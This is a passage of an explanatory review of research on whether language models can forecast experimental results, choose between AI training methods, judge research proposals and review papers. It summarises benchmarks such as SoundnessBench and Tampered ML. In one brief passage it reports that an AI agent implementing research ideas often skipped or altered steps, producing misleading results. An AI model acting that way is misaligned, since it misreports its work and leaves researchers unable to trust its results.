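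GPT-6 Astra could be scored on 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its squared error was 47% lower than that of predicting zero and 39% lower than that of predicting the average effect in the other papers. On the survey experiments, GPT-4's squared error before rescaling was only 10% lower than that of predicting zero, but those experiments were of a different kind and the models were asked in different ways. Newer models did not always do better. On the 21 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were close behind Astra, and only the older GPT-5.1 was clearly worse.

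The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. On SciPredict, the models' own ratings had been little help in deciding which predictions to trust. Someone planning a research programme could use such ranges to find the experiments whose results are hardest to predict, and run those first.

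The test did not include human forecasters. Its baselines, which predicted zero or the average of unrelated papers, are a low bar for an economist who has spent years studying cash transfers. The registered plans were unusually detailed, and the models tended to do better with longer plans, so the models may do worse on a rough idea for a study.

Shao and colleagues used a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the older method of simulating participants. They simulated two experiments that told people how many others cared about climate change. The simulated effects on intentions matched the human effects on three of four planned tests, but predicting no effect would have passed all four. The treatment moved real people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated people's by only 0.065. Halving the predictions, which worked well for GPT-4, would have made this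 prediction less accurate. A correction therefore has to come from the same model and similar experiments.

### Single trials and real behaviour

A model that predicts well across many experiments can still fail on a particular one. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two field trials encouraging COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They used GPT-4o and four open models (two versions each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3), all well behind the best models of late 2026. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. After fine-tuning on related trials and surveys, the four open models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

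GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, which matches the figure in the published paper on the trial. But the paper came out before OpenAI trained the model, so GPT-4o may have memorized the figure.

Fine-tuning the open models on a fifth of the trial's participants made their predictions much more sensible, but the models mostly reproduced the effects in that small sample, including its chance errors. In Sweden, their typical error across the five treatments was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting no effect for any treatment. Chance variation among the test participants alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points. A trial of this size can't distinguish a forecaster who understands the intervention from one who knows nothing about it, which is a good reason to test forecasters on many trials.

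Simulated participants seem to be especially poor at predicting real behaviour. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in tests of 11 climate interventions. They used three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. On a 100-point scale, the models' estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for simple regressions, which had the advantage of learning from human data. The models' errors were larger for people's actions than for their beliefs or their support for policies. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real people, but 0.39 among the people GPT-4o-mini simulated. Because the model made people's beliefs and actions more consistent than they are, an intervention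 that changed simulated people's beliefs would tend to change their actions too.

Li and Ji looked for the prompt that brought simulated people's individual answers closest to those of real participants. That prompt made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Someone who judges simulations only by how realistic their answers look could therefore choose one that predicts effects less accurately.

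The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate people making foreign-policy decisions in groups. The simulated effects had the same direction as those in the human groups in five of six comparisons, but the human experiments dated from 2022, so reports of them may have been in GPT-4o's training data. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity or social norms.

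### Surprising findings

A forecaster who only predicts the obvious could do well on most of these tests, because most experiments come out roughly as expected. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested models for this weakness using 40 published findings on the effects of policies, some of them counterintuitive. One counterintuitive finding is that parents picked up their children from daycare later after the daycare began fining lateness. For 26 of the findings, the models had to say whether the policy increased the outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference, so random guessing would score about 33%.

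GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on the surprising findings in this format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 64.8% and GPT-4.1 43.2%. The four models' average accuracy was almost the same on surprising findings (69%) as on obvious ones (68%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on surprising findings, compared with 27 on obvious ones. This format included only eight surprising findings, so one or two odd cases could account for the difference.

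The bigger problem is that Yanjie He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the training data, so GPT-5.2 may have recalled the answers. Recall was clearly not perfect, since the models got the daycare question right only 39% of the time even though the study is among the most cited in behavioural economics. But a score on well-known surprising results can't show whether a model would have predicted them without having seen them.

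That would take an unpublished result that surprised the experts, and the anger experiment contained one. The researchers expected people to judge angry women more harshly than angry men, but this bias did not reliably appear. However, the differences between men and women contributed so little to the 24 effects that GPT-4 could have made the same mistake and still reached its correlation of 0.89.

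## Predicting which of two AI methods works better

AI researchers often test a new way to train or prompt a model by running it and an older method on the same benchmarks to see which scores higher. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could pick the winner from descriptions of the two methods. Their system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on past comparisons, was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs. It also scored higher than a panel of researchers on a subset of 45 pairs, but that subset is too small to establish that the system was better. Later studies found that newer models can make useful predictions of this kind without fine-tuning.

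### How the pairs were made

Wen and colleagues collected papers from leading conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract each paper's research goal, the methods it compared and their scores, mostly from results tables. Claude then wrote a summary of each method that left out how well it worked. Papers tend to describe their own method in detail and competing methods only briefly, so Claude summarised those from the papers that introduced them.

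The scores for a pair always come from the same paper, because different papers may test methods under different conditions. The winner is the method that did better on more benchmarks. Suppose a paper compares two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). The first wins if it has the higher success rate on two of three benchmarks, even if the second is far ahead on the third. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

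Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was getting the direction of a score wrong, for example by treating a high rate of successful attacks as good in a paper about defending against them. In the last of four rounds of cross-checks, the students found wrong labels in 2.5% of the pairs they sampled, down from 11% in the first. The labels therefore match the papers closely, but the papers' results may still favour the authors' own method if they tuned it more carefully than its competitors.

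To prevent contamination, Wen and colleagues required at least one method in every test pair to have appeared after June 1, 2024, their cut-off date for GPT-4.1's knowledge. The 6,000 pairs they used for fine-tuning were older.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Since at least one of the two methods is new, the system can't look up the comparison, so it first searches for related findings and for work on the new method's parts. Each search retrieves 15 papers, which must date from before June 2024. The system summarises them in relation to the question, discards the irrelevant ones and decides whether to search again. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 then receives the goal, the two methods and the summaries, and predicts which method will work better.

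Retrieving papers helped only when the system used their full text. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42% with no retrieved papers, 39% with their abstracts and 53% with summaries of the full text. Fine-tuning on examples that gave only the winner of each pair made a larger difference, raising the score on the full test from 52% to 77%. Wen and colleagues also trained a version to reason before answering, using the model's own reasoning from cases where it had reached the right answer, and this version scored 48%. They suspect that a model with such low accuracy had often reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which left little to learn from those examples.

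Other models without fine-tuning, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, also scored around 50%, and Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. But the scoring rule makes this hard to judge. Each model was given every pair twice, with the order of the methods reversed, and got credit only if it picked the better method both times. A model that answered at random each time would score 25% on average, and one that always picked the first method would score 0%. A model would score about 50% if it chose consistently for an irrelevant reason, such as which method's name comes first in the alphabet.

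A model that scores 52% under this rule would score between 52% and 76% if it saw each pair in only one order, depending on how many of its failures came from changing its answer when the order changed. The untuned models may therefore have had some ability to predict which methods work better, but have been too sensitive to the order.

### The comparison with 25 researchers

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, such as reasoning and AI agents. About two thirds had published on their topic. Each researcher predicted the winners of the 6 to 12 pairs on their topic, spent about nine minutes per pair, and received $50 in total. The table gives the results as counts, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from them, and includes a separate test on unpublished ideas.

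| | Correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight | 27 of 45 | 60.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 21 of 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% |

The system got seven more pairs right than the experts' majority vote. If the system and the experts made their mistakes independently, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 5 percentage points in the experts' favour to 36 in the system's. The evidence for the system would be stronger if both mostly failed on the same pairs, but its lead would still be statistically significant only if the experts were right on no more than one of the pairs the system got wrong.

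The scoring rule disadvantaged the system, which had to judge each pair correctly in both orders, while the experts judged each pair once. Under the experts' rule, the system's expected score would be between 64% and 82%, so its real lead could be larger than seven pairs.

Wen and colleagues treat the best expert on each topic as a ceiling on human performance, but 60% is unimpressive for someone picked after the scores were known. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts also agreed with each other little more than guessers would. Each expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own answer counts towards the majority.

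The experts therefore showed no sign of being able to do this task, at least in nine minutes and from a summary. The system could do it, since chance can't explain its score of 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs. But no experts took the full test, and the 45 pairs seem to have been harder than average for the system too. The system had also learned from 6,000 comparisons made in the same way as the test, while the experts had no such practice. Some of its advantage may come from knowing what kinds of method tend to win in published papers.

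Unpublished ideas are a better test of whether the system can help a researcher decide what to try. Wen and colleagues obtained 33 pairs from a study in which researchers had implemented new ideas for prompting language models, some written by people and some by an AI agent. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing baseline, and the results had never appeared online. The system got 21 pairs right, and a consistent guesser would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always picking the baseline could also score well, but Wen and colleagues don't report that strategy's score.

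### Could the system be using superficial cues?

A system trained on thousands of winners and losers might learn to recognise how winning methods are described without learning to judge whether they work. A method's age is an obvious cue, because researchers usually publish a new method after it beats an old one. Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the newer or the older method had won, and the system's accuracy was similar in both groups. It slightly favoured longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing method's description did not mislead it much.

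Wen and colleagues then used a language model to look for cues they had not thought of. It compared small groups of methods that the system had preferred with groups it had rejected and suggested differences, such as the preferred methods being more specialised. Of 500 suggestions, 289 described between a quarter and three quarters of the winning methods, so the researchers could compare the system's accuracy on winners with and without each feature. On average, the system was right on 81% of pairs where the winner had the feature and 69% of pairs where it did not.

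A system that relied entirely on one of these features would have scored close to 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so no single feature explains the tested system's success. But the 12-point gap means that the features, or something correlated with them, influenced its choices. This isn't necessarily a fault, since more specialised methods may work better on the tasks they were designed for. A system that combined many weak cues could also pass these tests, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out some reliance on misleading features.

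They also fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5-turbo on the same pairs, which raised its score only from 45% to 54%. They offer this as further evidence against an easy shortcut, since the model should have been able to learn a simple pattern in the descriptions.

### Fine-tuning a much smaller model

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that a small model can also learn to make such predictions. The paper took 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that collected the scores of published methods on public leaderboards. Each question was about a single leaderboard instead of a majority of benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 20% to 77% on 869 test pairs. GPT-5 scored 61% without fine-tuning. The paper used the same rule about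 order and gives the chance score as 25%.

This test was easier than predicting future results because the training and test pairs came from the same years. On 705 newer pairs from fields other than language processing, such as speech synthesis, the advantage of fine-tuning almost disappeared, with GPT-5 scoring 46% and the best fine-tuned model 49%. These pairs were harder partly because they included methods with nearly equal scores, but this affected both models. Most of the small model's lead on the first test therefore seems to come from learning about those particular leaderboards.

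Some of what the best small model learned carried over to the pairs that Wen and colleagues had made. It scored 67% on them without training on any, 10 points below fine-tuned GPT-4.1 but well above untuned GPT-4.1. Untuned Qwen3-8B scored under 3% when it answered without reasoning, so it probably chose almost entirely by position.

The result weakens the argument from GPT-3.5-turbo's poor score, since a small model could learn much of what the task requires. The methods' age may explain part of the result, since most of the fine-tuned models favoured newer methods on the easiest leaderboard pairs. The model that scored 67% also tended to give superficial explanations, such as that one method was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

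### Do current models still need fine-tuning?

The studies of newer models did not repeat the test with the 45 pairs, which would be of little use now because the results may be in the models' training data. They instead used experiments that AI agents or the research teams had run, or logs of real training runs. None of these studies had human experts make the same predictions as the models.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two complete programs that agents had written for the same data-science problem. On 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Guessing would have scored 50%, and always choosing the more complex program 50.8%. The models did better when given a written report on the data as well as the code, so they were probably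 judging how well each program suited the problem.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave models a similar choice between two programs, repeated for 1,000 pairs, along with the scores of earlier attempts. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right 65% to 67% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 79% when an agent could first spend five minutes running small trial experiments, and to 84% with four hours. Human researchers also run quick trials before committing to a large experiment, so a test that forbids them may understate how well a model would choose in practice.

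Even the weaker form of prediction saved time. Foster and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, to choose which of 15 proposed programs an agent should run next. The model made its choices without running any trials, and they helped the agent reach the same average score in about 15 hours instead of 24.

The newest models tested in any of these studies did even better, though on a slightly different task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict how proposed changes would affect programs' scores in eight past data-science competitions. One change added the distance to each airport to the inputs of a program that predicts New York taxi fares. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted an improvement, but the real improvement was more than twice as large as it predicted. Over 269 changes, Opus 5.5 got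 the direction right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, got 72% and 69% right. The team ran each change only once, so some of the errors may reflect chance variation in the results.

Someone choosing an experiment has only the model's prediction and needs to know what result to expect from it. The figures published by Bansal and colleagues imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 (its R² of 0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61). For GPT-6 Astra, it averaged about 0.7. By this measure, the models' predictions were somewhat too large, as GPT-4's were for survey experiments. Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the real change was 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about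 1.2 on average. Any unsure forecaster will show this pattern, because sensible predictions vary less than outcomes do.

Models can also forecast experiments they designed themselves. Kanke had six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, propose small experiments based on recent papers and give the probability that each result would pass a set threshold. Their average squared error was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the overall success rate. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the list of experiments did about as well, so the extra reading the first copy did while designing the experiments did not measurably improve its forecasts.

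The best models can now easily predict the results of some comparisons between training methods. In Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw the first fifth of each run in a pair of training runs, and a description of a code change that would take effect later. Both models correctly predicted which run would end up ahead in all 36 pairs, while picking the run that was ahead so far was right only 46% of the time. All 36 pairs came from one set of runs, so they are weaker evidence than 36 unrelated comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning still helps small models. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on public records of past runs matched the best large model at forecasting how the error would fall during training, but not at forecasting the noisier rewards in reinforcement learning.

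Fine-tuning gave GPT-4.1 knowledge of how thousands of earlier comparisons had turned out. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) supplied this kind of knowledge in the prompt instead. They had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of changes to the way AI models are trained or run. Across five projects, the average correlation between its predicted ranking and the real one was 0.51 without records of past experiments and 0.77 with records from the same project.

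In one of these projects, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models and found that the worst model with records (0.64) did better than the best model without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort improved it to 0.89. A laboratory with good records of its own experiments may therefore gain more by showing them to a model than by switching to a better one.

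Records from other projects helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five projects. One reason is that a change that helped elsewhere may do harm in a project that already uses something similar. For example, one project already used an efficient training algorithm called Muon, and the proposed change was a variant of Muon. A simple statistical method that looked up similar changes in the other projects predicted an improvement, because most of those changes had helped. The variant made the results worse, and Opus 5 predicted this almost exactly without seeing any records.

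## Rating research ideas before and after they are carried out

Someone deciding which research to pursue usually has only a written proposal to go on. Expert reviewers reading such proposals preferred a language model's ideas to those of human researchers, but the model's ideas lost their lead after other researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea. Language models are also unreliable judges of proposals. With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved on average 74% of the proposals that came from papers that reviewers had found unsound.

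### Ideas from 49 researchers and one model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Of these, 49 wrote ideas, 79 reviewed them, and 24 did both. Every idea was for a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or making answers more factual. The team wanted ideas that people could later carry out, and prompting projects need little hardware. Each writer had ten days and received $300, plus another $1,000 if their idea was among the five rated highest.

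For each researcher's idea, a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. It looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, and removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200. Claude then compared the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds, and those with the most wins went to the reviewers. For a third group, Si picked 49 ideas from the same pool by hand, and only 17 of them matched the program's choices.

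A reviewer might have recognised the model's ideas by their style, so a language model rewrote all the proposals in the same format. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the model's proposals from the others did no better than guessing.

The reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal and scored it from 1 to 10. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers'. The ideas Si picked by hand averaged 5.34 overall, which suggests that a person could still pick better ideas from the pool than Claude could.

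The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The model's ideas, by contrast, were the winners of a contest among about 200.

### How well did reviewers agree?

To measure agreement between reviewers, Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66% and 72% for reviews of finished papers at two AI conferences.

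Si and colleagues also tested five ways of having a model judge the ideas, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a reviewing program from another project. The best, Claude's pairwise comparisons, matched the reviewers' average scores 53.3% of the time, and the worst did so 43.3% of the time. They conclude that models cannot yet evaluate ideas reliably. But the published percentages are all consistent with a set of 60 ideas, on which chance could move a score by about 13 points either way. The gap between Claude and the reviewers is fewer than two ideas, and the reviewers' score of 56.1% isn't clearly better than guessing.

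Claude had done much better on an earlier check, where it was shown pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals and picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The papers and decisions were already public, so Claude may have seen some of them in training. The proposals also described finished projects, so hindsight may have shaped them, as it may have shaped BrainBench's abstracts.

Overall scores correlated strongly with the reviewers' ratings of excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their ratings of feasibility (0.10). An idea that seemed novel could therefore score well even if the reviewer doubted it was feasible.

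### What happened when people did the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had researchers carry out 43 of these ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from people. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning where it came from. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust details such as datasets and baselines (existing methods used for comparison), but could not change the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, also unaware of each idea's source, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

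The table gives average scores out of 10. Reviewers scored "effectiveness" before the experiments by how well they expected the method to work, and afterwards by how well it had worked.

| | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
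| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. After the projects were carried out, the researchers' ideas scored slightly higher on each measure, but with only 43 projects those leads could be due to chance. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the leads significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study shows that the model's ideas lost their advantage, but does not establish that they were worse than the researchers' ideas.

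Part of the fall in ratings would have happened without any experiments. The 24 model ideas that people carried out had been rated 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while the average for all the model's ideas was about 5.5. The 19 human ideas that were carried out had been rated slightly below the average for all human ideas. When ratings are this noisy, a group that happened to score high will tend to score lower with new reviewers. Even if the ratings within each group had been pure noise, this would explain only about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the falls in effectiveness ratings for model and human ideas.

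Poor execution probably doesn't explain the rest. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for how closely the project followed the original idea. The people who carried out the model's ideas spent less time on them (94 hours, compared with 113 for the other group), but they were more familiar with the topics and had typically published more papers.

### Why the model's ideas lost their lead

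Before the experiments, reviewers often gave an idea credit on the assumption that it would work. One reviewer wrote that the outcome of a model's idea for reducing bias was "pretty hard to predict", and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, a reviewer gave one of the model's methods a low overall score because it turned out to be hardly better than asking a language model to be empathetic.

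The finished papers also showed problems that reviewers had overlooked in the proposals, such as weak baselines, unsuitable measurements and heavy computing requirements. A reader could in principle find such problems in a proposal. For instance, one of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that does not exist, which the researcher discovered when trying to use it.

The model was also worse at planning work that could be done in three months. It proposed testing one method by having native speakers of several languages rate the results, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the 24 model ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the 19 human ideas did. But when Si and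 colleagues left out those six, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than the scores of the human ideas.

### Did the early ratings predict anything?

If reviewers could recognise good ideas in advance, an idea's scores before and after the work should be positively correlated. The correlations ranged from −0.08 for novelty to 0.21 for excitement for the researchers' ideas, and from −0.32 for excitement to 0.17 for effectiveness for the model's ideas. The study included too few ideas to tell whether there was no relationship or a modest positive one. The comparison between the two groups is better evidence. Reviewers expected the model's methods to be more effective than the researchers' by over a point, but those methods turned out to be no more effective.

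Experts' ratings of untried ideas therefore poorly predicted how the ideas turned out. This matters for any test that treats such ratings as the right answers, as Baig and colleagues do with expert preferences between AI safety proposals. A model that shared the reviewers' taste for novel-sounding methods would have scored well against the ratings made before the ideas were carried out, but badly against those made afterward.

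These results come from ideas about prompting, written by a model from June 2024. The outcomes were also partly a matter of opinion, since reviewers judged whether a finished project was exciting. Repeating the study with newer models would be expensive, because each project cost about $2,700 in pay alone, though automation could reduce that. In 2024, Si and colleagues found that an AI agent that coded ideas often skipped or altered steps, which made its results misleading. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implements model-written ideas for training language models and runs the experiments. In one of its two settings, it could run over 90% of the ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 proposed. An idea that runs may still be bad, but the system makes it possible to compare many ideas by their results.

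### Models that approve too many proposals

A model could still be useful if it could only filter out proposals with serious flaws. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 1,099 proposals based on papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. ICLR reviewers score a paper's soundness (whether its methods and experiments support its claims) separately from their overall verdict. A proposal counted as sound if its paper's average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4, and as unsound if it was 2 or less. The benchmark excluded papers with scores in between and papers on which reviewers disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each remaining paper into a proposal by extracting its hypothesis and planned experiments and omitting the results.

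The 12 models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a standard prompt that asked for a justification and a verdict, they approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4 was the most balanced, approving 75% of the sound proposals and 35% of the unsound ones.

Training models to be agreeable does not seem to be the main reason they approve unsound proposals. A version of Qwen 3.5 without such training approved about as many of them as the version tuned to follow instructions. Larger Qwen models were generally more lenient than smaller ones. The content of the proposals still affected the models' judgments. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measurements in 100 sound proposals with ones from unrelated fields, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

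Subtler flaws seem to be harder for models to weigh than to notice. One proposal was to train a speech model on sound and video, then run it on sound alone to save computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan didn't include measuring how much computation the method used and called the omission important, but still approved the proposal because the datasets and most of the comparisons were good.

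### What a stricter prompt changes

Ho and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to reject a proposal unless the evidence for it was clear and compelling. The models then approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. If a laboratory received 100 proposals, half of them sound, an average model would approve 46 sound and 37 unsound proposals with the standard prompt, and 18 sound and 10 unsound ones with the strict prompt. Proposals approved under the strict prompt would be somewhat more likely to be sound, but the laboratory would lose 28 sound proposals to avoid 27 unsound ones.

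A prompt like this mostly changes how good a proposal has to look before the model approves it, and does much less to improve the model's ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. The average of the rates at which models rejected unsound proposals and approved sound ones was 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every proposal. Anyone using a model as a filter would have to adjust the prompt for that model, using proposals of known quality.

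Experts who judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results did better. The published percentages imply that they approved 17 of the 208 proposals that the reviews had marked as unsound and 69 of the 119 marked as sound. The table compares the experts with some of the models on the same proposals, again treating the reviews as correct.

| | Unsound rejected, standard prompt | Sound approved, standard prompt | Unsound rejected, strict prompt | Sound approved, strict prompt |
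|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 83% | 94% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 96% | 81% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 90% | 92% | 26% |
| Average of 12 models | 35% | 84% | 84% | 27% |
| Experts (no prompt) | 92% | 58% | – | – |

With the strict prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the same share of unsound proposals as the experts but approved less than half as many sound ones. GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt approved about as many sound proposals as the experts but more than three times as many unsound ones. The experts were better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, so strictness alone doesn't explain their advantage.

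### Are reviews the right answers?

The reviewers had read the papers with their results, and a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of the method. They criticized the speech proposal for unfair comparisons, but also for a lack of novelty, which is not supposed to affect a soundness score. A model that approves such a proposal may have judged the plan correctly.

The experts rejected 92% of the proposals labelled unsound, so the flaws in those proposals were mostly visible in the plans. The models also approved 65% of the proposals that the experts considered unsound, so the models' leniency does not depend on using reviews as labels. The "sound" labels seem less reliable, since the experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals labelled sound. The reviewers may have been reassured by good results or by details that the extracted plan left out, or the experts may have been too harsh.

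When the models rejected proposals labeled sound under the strict prompt, this is therefore weaker evidence of error than when they approved unsound ones under the standard prompt. But Ho and colleagues also looked at sound proposals from papers that the conference had selected for special presentation. Under the strict prompt, the models still rejected 61% of these, compared with 64% of all the sound proposals, so doubtful labels probably explain only a small part of the high rejection rate.

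The test is also easier than real selection in one respect. Its 1,099 proposals come from over 35,000 submissions, and Ho and colleagues kept only the clear cases. Most proposals a laboratory has to decide on would be in the middle.

### Newer models and planted flaws

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, used planted flaws instead of reviews. They took experiments from well-received machine learning papers and had a language model add one methodological flaw to each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. For example, the flaw might give the new method more tuning than its competitors. The judge sees each pair in both orders and must pick the sounder version both times, as in Wen and colleagues' test, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

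Claude Opus 5 scored 78% on 1,858 pairs, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Claude Fable 5 scored about 80%, excluding the pairs it refused to answer. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for a group of models, so these scores probably understate how often the models would catch such flaws in general. People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample, and based on their checks, an estimated 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. The highest score a model could be expected to reach is therefore below 100%.

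The errors resemble GPT-5.4's approval of the speech proposal. Models often identified the planted flaw but excused it because the flawed version was more detailed, more transparent or closer to common practice. In one pair, the flawed version left failed cases out of the results. One model called this a warning sign when it read the original first, but praised it when it read the flawed version first. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt told them that one of the two designs was flawed. Because the models had to choose one design, this warning could not make them reject everything, as the strict prompt had made GPT-5.4 do.

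Someone screening proposals usually has no flawless copy to compare them with. When models scored each version separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in only 69% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Every model did worse than when it saw both versions together. Ebadian and colleagues did not measure how well people do at this. Their human checkers saw the differences highlighted and knew that one version had been altered, so their task was much easier than the models'.

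## Reviewing papers

Reviewers of a finished paper can see its results, so they have less to predict than people who judge proposals. They must find errors, decide which ones matter and judge whether the results support the conclusions. The best AI systems find 71% to 81% of the errors that researchers plant in papers. In the largest expert-graded comparison, the share of criticisms that scientists rated as correct, important and well supported was higher for GPT-5.2 than for the best human reviewer. But AI reviewers often misjudge how much a problem matters, and they give higher scores to papers that a model has merely reworded.

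Researchers have mainly measured whether AI reviewers raise the same points as human reviewers, whether their scores match human decisions, and whether experts or authors consider their criticisms correct and important. Only expert grading can credit a model with noticing something the human reviewers missed.

### Do AI and human reviewers raise the same points?

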